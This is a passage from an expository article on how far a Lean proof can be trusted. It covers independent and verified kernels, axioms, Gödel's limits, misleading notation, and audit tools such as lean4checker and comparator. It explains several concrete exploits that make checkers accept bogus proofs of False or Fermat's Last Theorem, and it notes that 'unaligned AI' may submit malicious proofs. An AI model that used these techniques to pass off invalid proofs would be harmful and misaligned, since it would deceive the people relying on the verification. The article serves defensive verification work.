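0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0000008

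which is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse. Almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third checker with the same shared faults leaves that term where it was, whereas cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth makes it ten times smaller. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any small failure rate. With a rate of one in a thousand, the shared term already matches the independent one when the checkers have only about one fault in a thousand in common.

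Bug #14807, the second of Selsam's three, was a shared fault of this kind. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof that a number with some property exists might use 3, and another might use 5. If a user could extract the number from each proof, the equality of the proofs would give 3 = 5. The kernel therefore forbids projecting data out of a proof. To enforce this, it has to identify proofs, which requires determining whether an expression is a statement. It simplified the expression's type and checked whether the result was `Prop`, the type of statements. When the simplification got stuck halfway, the kernel should have reported an error, but it treated the expression as something other than a statement. It then skipped the guard on projections, so an attacker could extract the data and derive `False`.

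Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, although it has a different author and is written in a different language. According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug, even though its design is much closer to the official kernel's. A checker's independence is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will catch a given fault. The official kernel's code for inductive types contained a second copy of the faulty test, which needed a separate fix.

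The calculation also wrongly treats the crafted file as a random draw. An attacker can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then combine the two exploits. They must be combined into a single declaration that both kernels accept, because if the file contains one exploit after the other, each kernel rejects the one meant for the other kernel. This is easy when one kernel skips a check, as the Collatz "disproof" showed. The total work is then closer to the sum of the two searches, so multiplying the kernels' failure rates overstates the protection against a deliberate attack.

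More kernels still make an attack harder, especially if users keep them up to date. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has shipped with the kernels nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a project and checks it with all four inside a sandbox. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer. He warns that the present method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

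### What Lean4Lean has proved

A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof about the checker itself. Lean4Lean is the oldest such project for Lean 4. Carneiro formally defined the rules of Lean's type theory and set out to prove that his checker follows them.

He has done this for the program's four central functions. One decides whether two expressions are equal, two simplify expressions, and one works out types. For example, the theorem about the first is that if it receives two well-typed expressions and returns "equal", the rules derive the equality. Lean's type theory contains expressions whose simplification never ends, so each function stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

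Carneiro's paper lists the gaps that remained in the proof. The proof covers type checking against a fixed set of definitions and theorems, but not adding a new one, which any useful kernel must do. It also omits inductive types and projections, where several of the 2026 bugs turned up. And it relies on conjectures about the type theory, including unique typing, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro had earlier published a proof of unique typing, but one of its lemmas was wrong. Other arguments establish the logic's consistency without that lemma.

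The unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug. Every expression in Lean carries a 64-bit field, and 20 of those bits record how far its unbound variables reach, so the kernel can quickly check whether it has any. If the number was too large to fit, Lean printed an error message and continued with zero, which means "no unbound variables". Carneiro could not prove that the field was always right, and he worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit. He used universe levels, the indices by which Lean ranks its types, which have a similar field. The level max(0, u) is the same as u, so a tester would have little reason to wrap u in "max(0, …)" about 17 million times. Doing so overflows the field, and Lean then treats the expression as if it did not contain u. The result must therefore be the same for every u, which makes level 0 equal to level 1 and the system inconsistent.

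In October 2026, de Moura expected the verification to be finished within a few months. In early December, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reported rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

### Con-leche and con-ron

Breitner had not wanted to wait, so at the end of July 2026 he asked Claude for a modified nanoda that would justify each of its steps while it ran. It would interpret every Lean expression *e* as a set, written [*e*]. Whenever the checker simplified *e* to *e′*, it would also prove in set theory that [*e*] = [*e′*], and whenever it found that *e* had type *t*, it would prove that [*e*] is a member of [*t*]. Such a program gives a guarantee only about each proof it has accepted, not about proofs in general.

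The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, partly because of how it had to handle function application. An ordinary kernel applies a function to an argument *a* by substituting *a* into the function's body without a further check. This is valid only if *a* belongs to the function's domain. The set-theoretic facts already proved did not guarantee this, so the checker had to work out the types again, extra work that Breitner calls the "certification tax".

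A by-product of this attempt is a tool that builds any Lean inductive type out of five basic ones and proves that the construction obeys the expected rules. The tool is relevant to Paulson's complaint about large kernels because it moves this work outside the kernel, much as HOL Light does. It also caught both exploits of the order-dependent cache.

Con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, comes with a single proof about the whole program. As de Moura states the theorem, every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, theorems and axioms in a file. A model interprets each type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. `False` has no proofs, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would denote a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

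This guarantee differs slightly from kernel correctness. The theorem doesn't establish that con-leche accepts only what Lean's rules derive, so con-leche could in principle accept a step that the rules forbid but that holds in the model. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true. However, the guarantee can't cover every axiom. A file that adds something like `sorryAx` has no model, so con-leche must either reject such files or exclude them from its guarantee.

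The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. A bug in that kernel could have let through a bogus proof that con-leche is sound, but other programs can also check the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena includes an export of con-leche's development among its valid files, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, but this is much weaker evidence, because a program that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own soundness.

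A proof about con-leche's source code does not cover the Lean compiler and runtime that turn the code into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm, which means roughly that con-ron accepts only what the original algorithm would accept. The two checkers have independent compilers and runtimes, which is where de Moura expects any remaining soundness bugs to be, but their methods are not independent, and they decline exactly the same nine files in the Arena.

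Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, is a verified version of HOL Light whose correctness theorem extends to the machine code. Con-ron's proof covers only the Rust program, so its users still have to trust the Rust compiler and the way Aeneas represents Rust in Lean.

### Gödel's limit

Con-leche's theorem needs its assumption about set theory, and no other proof could avoid it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Suppose Lean proved, with no extra assumption, that some checker never accepts a proof of `False` and that, given enough time and memory, the checker accepts everything Lean's rules derive. Lean would then have proved that its rules do not derive `False`, which means it would have proved its own consistency, and it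 can do that only if it is inconsistent.

John Harrison met this limit in 2006, when he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own core. He proved two weaker results instead. HOL Light can prove that its logic minus the axiom of infinity is consistent, and with an added axiom that provides a larger universe of sets, it can prove that the whole logic is consistent. For Lean, a similar assumption has to be at least as strong as Lean's logic. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* matches that logic in strength with ordinary set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes.

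Verifying a checker moves trust from its code to an assumption about sets. A consistency proof that needed no assumption would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The faults people found in Lean in 2026 were in its code, not in its rules. A verified checker excludes all mistakes in its own code, including those nobody has thought of, and the assumption it relies on has nothing to do with caches or missing checks. That assumption is also easier to trust than a kernel that changes with every release, because logicians have studied assumptions of that kind for decades.

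The proof also has to be updated for those changes. Lean's developers are rewriting parts of the kernel to simplify it, and as Arthur Adjedj submits the new code, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs the proof. If a change let the kernel accept a proof of `False`, as Carneiro's overflowing field did, he could not repair it. Somebody still has to read the soundness theorem itself, because it can be misstated like any other formal statement.

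## Axioms: what a derivation is relative to

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement can be derived from certain axioms, so the derivation supports the statement only for someone who has reason to rely on those axioms. In Lean, an axiom is a constant declared with a type but no definition, and the kernel checks only that the type is well formed. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, axioms that are false or inconsistent with one another undermine any proof that uses them.

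### The three standard axioms

`propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace "n is even" with "n + 1 is odd" wherever it appears.

`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotients, which treat related things as equal. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 3 and 15 name the same hour. Lean has a built-in way to form the quotient of a type by a relation, with a function that maps each element of the type into the quotient. The axiom states that this function maps related elements to the same value, so 3 and 15 become the same hour. Mathlib builds the real numbers as a quotient of sequences of rationals, treating sequences that approximate the same number as equal.

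`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has a member and returns a particular member. The kernel forbids extracting 3 from one proof of an existence statement and 5 from another, but choice is consistent with this restriction because it returns the same member whichever proof it receives. There is no rule for working out which member that is. Together with the other two axioms, choice implies the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Many theorems therefore depend on `Classical.choice` even though their authors never used it directly, because a proof by contradiction is enough to bring it in.

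Most mathematicians use all three axioms without comment. The Lean manual describes them as "known to be consistent", but this assumes that set theory is itself consistent.

### Reading the axiom list

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to run `#print axioms` on a finished theorem and check that only the three standard axioms appear. Besides `sorryAx`, the list may include a name containing `_native`, which means the proof relies on compiled code. Any other name belongs to a custom axiom, and the proof then establishes the theorem only if that axiom is sound.

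A custom axiom can be quite reasonable. A project might declare a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet and go on to prove its consequences. But it is easy to copy a theorem down wrongly, as in this example:

```lean
axiom sub_add_back (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a

theorem oops : 1 = 0 := sub_add_back 0 1
```

The axiom that subtracting a number and adding it back gives the original number is false for Lean's natural numbers, though it looks harmless. Subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and 0 − 1 + 1 is 1, whereas the axiom makes it 0. The kernel accepts `oops` because 1 = 0 follows from the axiom. `#print axioms oops` prints only the axiom's name, `sub_add_back`, so the reader still has to look up the statement and judge whether it is true.

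Axioms can also contradict each other even when each is consistent on its own. For example, a logician might want to assume that every function from natural numbers to natural numbers is computed by some program, which is compatible with type theories that lack choice. But in Lean, excluded middle lets us define the function that takes n and returns 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program computes that function, so the new axiom contradicts Lean's standard ones.

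An author can avoid a custom axiom by making the assumption a hypothesis of the theorem. The axiom list then won't show the assumption, so readers will find it only by reading the theorem statement.

### How strong Lean's logic is

Logicians usually measure a system against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Carneiro did this for Lean in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, where he proved that Lean is consistent if, for every finite number n, ZFC is consistent with the existence of n inaccessible cardinals.

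An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size larger than that of the natural numbers. It cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. According to nLab's *inaccessible cardinal*, the sets built up below such a size form a model of set theory. ZFC therefore cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

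Lean needs these sizes because it ranks types in a hierarchy of universes to avoid the contradiction that Girard found in a type of all types. `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. A set-theoretic model must interpret `Type 0` as a set large enough to contain every function type and inductive type formed from its members. In his talk slides, Carneiro interprets `Type 0` as the sets below the first inaccessible cardinal, `Type 1` as those below the second, and so on up the hierarchy. He interprets a false statement as the empty set and a true one as a set with a single member, which stands for all its proofs.

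A derivation of `False` would be finite, so interpreting it would take only some finite number k of inaccessible cardinals. As in the soundness proof for con-leche, the derivation would put a member in the empty set, so set theory with k inaccessible cardinals would be inconsistent. The assumption cannot be weakened, because Lean can construct a model of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces the thesis abstract, in which Carneiro calls his result optimal for this reason and the assumption relatively weak by the standards of large cardinals.

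The thesis describes the logic of Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures. Carneiro writes that the old proof no longer applies directly, though work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. The soundness theorem for con-leche helps because it concerns a checker for Lean 4.

A mathematician may accept that inaccessible cardinals lead to no contradiction without believing that they exist. Whether believing that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are true, is enough to accept a theorem proved from them depends on the theorem.

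### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. A derivation in PA is a finite text, and a text can be coded as a number, so "PA is inconsistent" can be stated as a claim about numbers. This claim, labelled I, is that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms.

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. If they are right, then I, the statement that PA is inconsistent, is false. Suppose I is added to PA as an axiom. If the resulting theory, PA + I, were inconsistent, PA would refute I and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot do that. So PA + I is consistent, even though it proves the false statement I.

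No calculation will expose the mistake. PA + I proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1, but for each particular number it also proves, correctly, that this number does not. Deriving a contradiction from these results would require combining infinitely many of them, and a derivation can use only finitely many.

Bresolin and Mamino make the same point about ZFC. Adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent if ZFC is, but they remark that a proof in it would hardly persuade anyone. One can construct a model of this theory in Lean. Inside the model, one of its natural numbers codes a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC. Lean's `Nat` contains no such number, so the model's natural numbers must include more than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

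Someone could do the same to Lean by adding an axiom that some number codes a Lean derivation of `False`. If Lean is consistent, so is the extended system, and nobody could expose the axiom by deriving `False` from it. A person would have to look up the axiom and understand it to see that it is false.

### When consistency is enough

For one important kind of theorem, none of this matters. The theorem has to have the form "every number n passes this test", where the test is a program that always finishes and answers pass or fail. Logicians call such claims Π₁. Suppose that a theory is consistent, that it is strong enough to reproduce any finite calculation, and that it proves a claim of this form. The claim is then true, for the following reasons:

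1. Suppose the claim were false. Then some particular number m would fail the test.
2. Running the test on m would take a finite number of steps and end in "fail".
3. The theory can reproduce every one of those steps, so it would prove "m fails".
4. The theory also proves that every number passes, and so it proves "m passes".
5. It would therefore prove a contradiction, but it is consistent. So no number fails, and the claim is true.

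The argument doesn't require the axioms to be true. PA + I has a false axiom, but any claim of this form that it proves is true. Similarly, someone who thinks inaccessible cardinals don't exist can accept such a theorem from Lean, provided that assuming they exist is consistent.

Fermat's Last Theorem has the required form. It says that a^k + b^k never equals c^k when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and k is at least 3. Each quadruple (a, b, c, k) can be listed and tested by exact arithmetic. For example, (3, 4, 5, 3) passes because 27 + 64 is 91 and 5³ is 125. If some quadruple failed, Lean could prove the equation by calculation, which would contradict a Lean proof of the theorem. It is hard in practice to show that a particular Lean proof could have avoided inaccessible cardinals, because the whole library uses universes. But a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes that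 the theorem is true without this step, as long as assuming those cardinals exist doesn't lead to a contradiction.

The Riemann hypothesis looks quite different. It concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and its usual statement contains no test of whole numbers. But Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is equivalent to the following inequality for every whole number n ≥ 1:

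σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds.

A program can only approximate the right side, so it could miss a violation if the two sides were extremely close. But if some n broke the inequality, the left side would exceed the right by a definite amount, which a sufficiently accurate calculation would reveal. So the test can take two numbers, n and a number of decimal places, and answer "fail" only if a calculation to that accuracy proves that n breaks the inequality. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if every such pair passes.

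If Lean derives the Riemann hypothesis in its usual form, it can also derive that every pair passes this test, because Lagarias's argument is ordinary mathematics that Lean's logic can reproduce. If Lean is consistent, every pair does pass, and by Lagarias's theorem the Riemann hypothesis is true. A derivation from the three standard axioms therefore settles the hypothesis for anyone who accepts that those axioms are consistent, even if they reject the set theory used to model them.

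### Claims that need more than consistency

The argument fails for existence claims, such as "some number fails this test". If a proof supplies the number, a reader can run the test without trusting the axioms. But a proof may not identify the number, and a consistent theory such as PA + I can prove that one exists when none does.

Many famous conjectures combine "every" with "some". The twin prime conjecture asserts that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. A counterexample would be a number with no such pairs beyond it. No finite calculation could confirm that, because the search for the next pair would never end, so step 2 of the argument fails. The Collatz conjecture has the same difficulty. A computer could check a counterexample whose sequence returned to its starting number without reaching 1, but no finite run could confirm one whose sequence grew without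 limit.

Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. She accepts ZFC and the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and knows that Lean is consistent if these assumptions are consistent. They conclude that she should believe the conjecture, though Lean's consistency alone would not justify that belief.

Their reason is a stronger theorem, that Lean proves a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. To go from Lean to set theory, they show that Carneiro's model interprets `Nat` as a set that matches the ordinary natural numbers, including addition and multiplication, so a Lean theorem about `Nat` becomes a theorem of set theory about those numbers. In the other direction, they start from a model of set theory that Benjamin Werner built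 inside type theory in 1997 and check in Lean that its natural numbers match `Nat`. The proof needs this match because a model of set theory can have the wrong natural numbers, as the one in which ZFC is "inconsistent" does.

So if the mathematician believes that her set theory is right about the natural numbers, and not only that it is consistent, she can believe what Lean proves about them. The theorem covers only statements in a language that can describe particular functions on the real numbers, including most of those in everyday mathematics, but cannot express a claim about all functions on the real numbers at once.

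### When compiled code supplies an axiom

Some axioms enter a proof because the author wants to save time. To prove that a particular number passes a test, an author can use the tactic `decide`, which by default has the kernel run the test while checking the proof, but this is slow. According to Lean's documentation, the alternative, `native_decide`, compiles the test to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom if it is "true".

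Until early 2026, these proofs all used one general axiom, and the kernel ran the computation by calling compiled code. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that the tactic now runs the computation and records its result. Since Lean 4.29.0, each computation has had its own axiom, so the axiom list shows which results a proof takes from compiled code. An independent checker cannot confirm these results because it has no access to Lean's compiler.

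A proof that uses `native_decide` has a larger trusted base, which includes the compiler and a lot of library code. Lean lets an author give a function two versions, a definition for the kernel and a faster program for the compiler. The two should always give the same answer, but Lean does not require a proof that they do.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem using a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled version. They found the fault while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The function, `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, cuts a piece out of a string, and they used it to extract one byte at an astronomically distant position. The logical definition gives the empty string, because nothing is there. The compiled version returned the entire original string, which in their example was "a truly marvelous proof".

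The "proof" evaluates the same expression in both ways. Ordinary evaluation shows that the piece is empty, and native evaluation adds an axiom that it is not. Together they make the empty string equal to a non-empty one. This gives `False`, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed its usual blue check marks, but when Trail of Bits ran `#print axioms` on the theorem, named `flt`, the command listed four axioms: the standard three and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`.

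The kernel made no mistake, because the theorem does follow from those four axioms. The argument about consistency does not apply, even though Fermat's Last Theorem has the right form, because the fourth axiom makes the system inconsistent. Although no calculation can refute the false claim I, the kernel can refute a wrong result from native evaluation by carrying out the computation itself, if the logical definition is available and there is enough time and memory.

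The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A contributor proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and another removed the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days later. These changes repaired one function, but every other function with a separate compiled version still needs its two versions to agree. The Lean Language Reference treats native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, where the additional code is fixed and vetted, but warns that direct use can produce invalid proofs whenever the two evaluations differ.

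Authors can avoid this risk by leaving the calculation to the kernel, but that takes work. Mian and Siddique (2026) did so in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*. The conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful, where a number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, as 8 and 9 are. They proved in Lean, using only the three standard axioms, that there is no such triple below 10¹⁴.

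They first reduced the calculation needed. An even number not divisible by 4 cannot be powerful, because 2 divides it only once. Any triple that starts with an even number contains such a number, so a triple of powerful numbers must start with an odd one. Its first and last members are then odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. Below 10¹⁴ there are seven such pairs. The first is 25 and 27, but 26 is not powerful because it is not divisible by 4. The other six fail in a similar way.

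The kernel still had to confirm that the list of pairs was complete. One large check took 12.6 seconds for numbers up to 10⁸ but ran out of usable memory at 10⁹, so Mian and Siddique split the work into thousands of smaller checks, which took about 46 hours of processor time. An earlier search with ordinary software had reached 10²², a hundred million times further, but relying on it requires trusting an unpublished program, its compiler and the person who ran it.

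## Whether the statement on the page is the statement that was checked

A derivation from good axioms supports the formula that the kernel received, but people almost always read text instead of that formula. Before the kernel receives anything, a parser turns the author's text into expressions, and the elaborator works out what each symbol means. When Lean displays a theorem, a printer turns the kernel's expression back into text. The kernel checks none of these programs. If one of them has a bug, or if an author has changed how it treats a symbol, a valid proof can appear under a statement that it does not prove.

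A better kernel does not ensure that the statement on the page is the one that was checked. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) presents a proof checker for Isabelle with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Its users must still trust the part of Isabelle that reads their files, because they cannot examine the internal data the checker starts from.

### Sound systems with misleading displays

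*Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) describes a version of HOL Light that lets users withdraw a definition. Suppose a user defines X as 0 and gets the theorem "X = 0", then withdraws the definition, defines X as 1 and gets "X = 1". The two theorems seem to imply 0 = 1, but the kernel does not allow them to be combined. It identifies a constant by its definition as well as its name, so it treats the two Xs as different constants. The printer shows only the name, so the theorems contradict each other as displayed, even though the system has proved nothing false.

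Wiedijk named this fault Pollack-inconsistency, after Robert Pollack. A system is Pollack-inconsistent if the theorems it displays can contradict one another, or be plainly false, even though the theorems it has proved are fine. This can happen when the displayed text does not determine the statement, so that typing the text back in may produce a different one. To remedy this, Wiedijk proposes that a system should always be able to read back what it prints. He had already defined the term in a paper written in 2010 and published in 2012. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, that paper also showed that the proof assistants of the time were Pollack-inconsistent to some extent. The ordinary version of HOL Light was among them, and Wiedijk remarks that apparently nobody considered this a serious problem.

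Mark Adams did consider it serious. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), gives a short piece of HOL Light code that produces this theorem:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

The kernel proved that there is an x equal to a particular variable, which is trivial. But the code gave that variable the text `!y. y` as its name. In HOL Light's notation `?` means "there is" and `!` means "for every", so the line appears to mean that some number equals every number.

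Types can mislead in the same way. HOL Light never prints them, so a theorem about one particular type may look like a theorem about every type. For example, "for all x and y, x = y" is true if x and y range over a type with a single element, but the printed statement omits that restriction.

Isabelle can print types, but it omits those that a reader or the parser could infer from the rest. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) found that the 2025-2 release sometimes omitted too many. For a pair of constants c and d that had to share a type, its annotation algorithm produced only "(c, d)". When Isabelle read this back, it allowed the two types to differ, which made the expression more general than the original. They fixed the bug and wrote machine-checked proofs that a simplified version of the algorithm always prints enough types. The proofs do not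 cover several small optimizations, and the bug was in an optimization.

Printing every bracket and type would avoid the ambiguity but make statements much harder to read. Adams gives the example of the HOL Light statement that x < y implies x ≤ y, which takes one short line in ordinary notation and six lines when printed in full. A reader checking a long theorem in that form would probably make mistakes.

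Lean users can also change notation themselves. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul

theorem surprise : 2 + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The first line makes `+` stand for multiplication of natural numbers. The kernel receives the true statement that 2 times 3 is 6 and accepts the proof, which uses no axioms. Lean also uses the new notation for display, so the editor shows "2 + 3 = 6". Typing that text back into the same file produces the same statement. The example therefore passes Wiedijk's test of reading back what was printed. That test can show that the parser and printer are consistent, but a reader who takes `+` to mean addition is still misled.

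### Auditing a finished proof

Adams proposed that independent experts audit large formal proofs, much as engineers assess safety-critical equipment. The auditor first reruns the project, then exports its proofs and replays them in a second system with a trustworthy kernel and an unambiguous display. There the auditor examines the display settings, the axioms, and the final theorem with all the definitions it depends on. The original proof scripts no longer matter, because the second system has its own record of what it proved.

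Adams tried this on part of Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The part he chose, about 450,000 lines, formalizes the main text of the proof. Replaying the exported proofs took around six hours in HOL Zero, a small prover designed for such checks, and just over half an hour in a stripped-down HOL Light. Both systems displayed the same final theorem as the original. Adams calls this a partial audit. He read the statement of the conjecture and the definition of a packing but not some of the other definitions, and he was not independent because he had worked on Flyspeck himself.

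Adams also set his readers a puzzle by printing a lemma from Flyspeck in which he had changed an exponent from 2 to 4. The altered lemma is false, but HOL Light accepted it because the proof script called a helper function, already in the project's files, that could turn arbitrary data into a theorem without going through the kernel. Adams doubts that a manager or an auditor would notice such a call in one of many 5,000-line scripts. His own procedure would expose it, because the altered file fails to build in the version of HOL Light that exports proofs. He concludes that an auditor should "pessimistically assume malicious intent" instead of arguing that an innocent author would be unlikely to hit a known flaw.

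An independent checker is less useful for an audit if it does not display the statements it has checked. At the time, Coqchk, the separate checker for Rocq, could list the theorems it had checked only by name, so an auditor could learn that `main_theorem` was valid without seeing its statement.

In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Chow (2025) asked whether Lean 4 could support this kind of audit. He suspected that even a separate recheck might not be fully independent, since people would be tempted to use the same version of the arithmetic library GMP both times. Lean can export proofs for other programs to check, and its developers have used this to build a procedure that resembles Adams's in several respects.

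### Honest and malicious proof attempts

The procedure is the last and strictest of four checks in The Lean Language Reference. Which check a user needs depends on whether the proof attempt is honest or malicious. An honest attempt aims to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes or buggy tactics, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The manual includes "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in this class.

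It makes sense to classify unreviewed proofs by what they might contain, because the label determines which checks to run, and someone who has not reviewed a file cannot rule out that it contains a trick, whatever its origin. An unreviewed proof can therefore be labelled "malicious", even though the word is odd for a file that nobody meant as a deception.

### From check marks to lean4checker

The first check is the editor's pair of blue marks, which show that Lean has elaborated the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it. They protect against an incomplete proof, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, an unintentional bug in a tactic, and a proof that Lean is still checking in the background. The marks apply to the statement as Lean reads it under the notation in force in the file and its imports, so `surprise` gets the marks too. A user who relies on them has to trust that the people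 who wrote the imported libraries were honest, stated their theorems correctly and used no unsound axioms.

The second check, `#print axioms`, shows any unfinished proofs and extra axioms in those libraries. It does not examine the statement, and it lists no axioms for `surprise`. The user still has to trust the libraries' authors to be honest, because a metaprogram can use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked.

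The third check, lean4checker, catches that trick. When Lean builds a project, it stores the declarations and proofs in compiled `.olean` files. The tool reads these files and replays their contents through the kernel. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, which can arise when Lean processes proofs in parallel or imports other files. The manual recommends running it automatically whenever a project changes, partly to deter simple attacks.

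This level of checking still assumes that the compiled files are well formed, since lean4checker does not validate their structure, and that nobody has used Lean's flexible syntax to change what the statement means. `surprise` passes this check too, because the kernel receives a valid proof that 2 times 3 is 6.

To catch the redefined `+`, a tool needs a reference statement to compare the theorem with. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the Lean community program SafeVerify takes two compiled files: a target, which contains the statement to prove, and a submission. If the target uses the ordinary `+`, its statement differs from the submission's, even though both print as "2 + 3 = 6".

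### The malformed file of January 2026

On 4 January 2026, Hanson posted a bogus Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both SafeVerify and lean4checker (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). Its axiom list contained only `propext`. The file gave the kernel a malformed number that ordinary Lean code cannot construct, and the kernel's fast arithmetic produced contradictory results for it.

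Both tools load compiled files straight into memory, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator, the tool in the manual's fourth check, rejected the proof because it first writes the proof out as text and reads it back. The text could only represent an ordinary number, and the proof didn't work with one.

Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in the same discussion that Lean's everyday mode is designed for well-intentioned users and skips some checks for speed. The kernel does not check that every object it receives was built in the normal way. Böving argued that doing so at every step would be impractical, and he suspected that Rocq's kernel could be exploited in a similar way. Within six hours, SafeVerify's developer published a fix that rejects the kind of unsafe definition Hanson had used. But Böving's argument applies to any tool that loads compiled files from an attacker,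 and he thought the only consistent defence was not to load them.

Some participants wondered who needed such protection. Vlad Tsyrklevich wrote that AI companies might care whether somebody could game a Lean proof, but he was more worried about his own computer, because reading a proof interactively means running its author's code. Böving pointed to automated competitions. He also wanted a judge that could settle public claims that Lean was broken, since the developers could not answer every trick individually. Hanson thought his file could in principle have claimed bounties on a website that paid for proofs, though the site's developer said it used play money because he was not confident it was robust.

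The case for protection has since become stronger. An earlier version of the page in The Lean Language Reference reserved the strictest check for proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to these and recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

### Comparator and the challenge file

Comparator's user starts by writing a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Another party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* page describes what happens next:

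1. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports both results as text.
3. It compares the theorem's statement in the solution with the one in the challenge, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
5. It has a kernel check the exported solution.

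The third step catches `surprise`. If the challenge contains `2 + 3 = 6` with ordinary addition, the solution has a different expression in the same place, so comparator rejects it. A file that changed the definition of a prime number would fail for the same reason, even if it left the theorem's line unchanged.

The fifth step has changed during 2026. Comparator at first used only Lean's official kernel, then added nanoda as an option. For proofs that may be malicious, the current manual tells users to run `lake comparator --paranoid`, which checks the solution with several independently written kernels, so a bad proof has to get past all of them.

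These guarantees hold only if the user controls or trusts everything the challenge imports and has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox. Code in the solution can run during compilation, so it could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one. The guarantees also depend on the sandbox being secure and comparator's own code being correct.

Some challenges leave more than the proof open. An organiser who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask for a definition of `ChallengeSolution`, meant to be either "true" or "false", and a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it:

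```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

A contestant can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence is then trivial to prove, and comparator accepts the solution because the definition has the right name and type and the proof is valid. According to Reservoir's page, solutions to such challenges always need a further check, possibly by a person.

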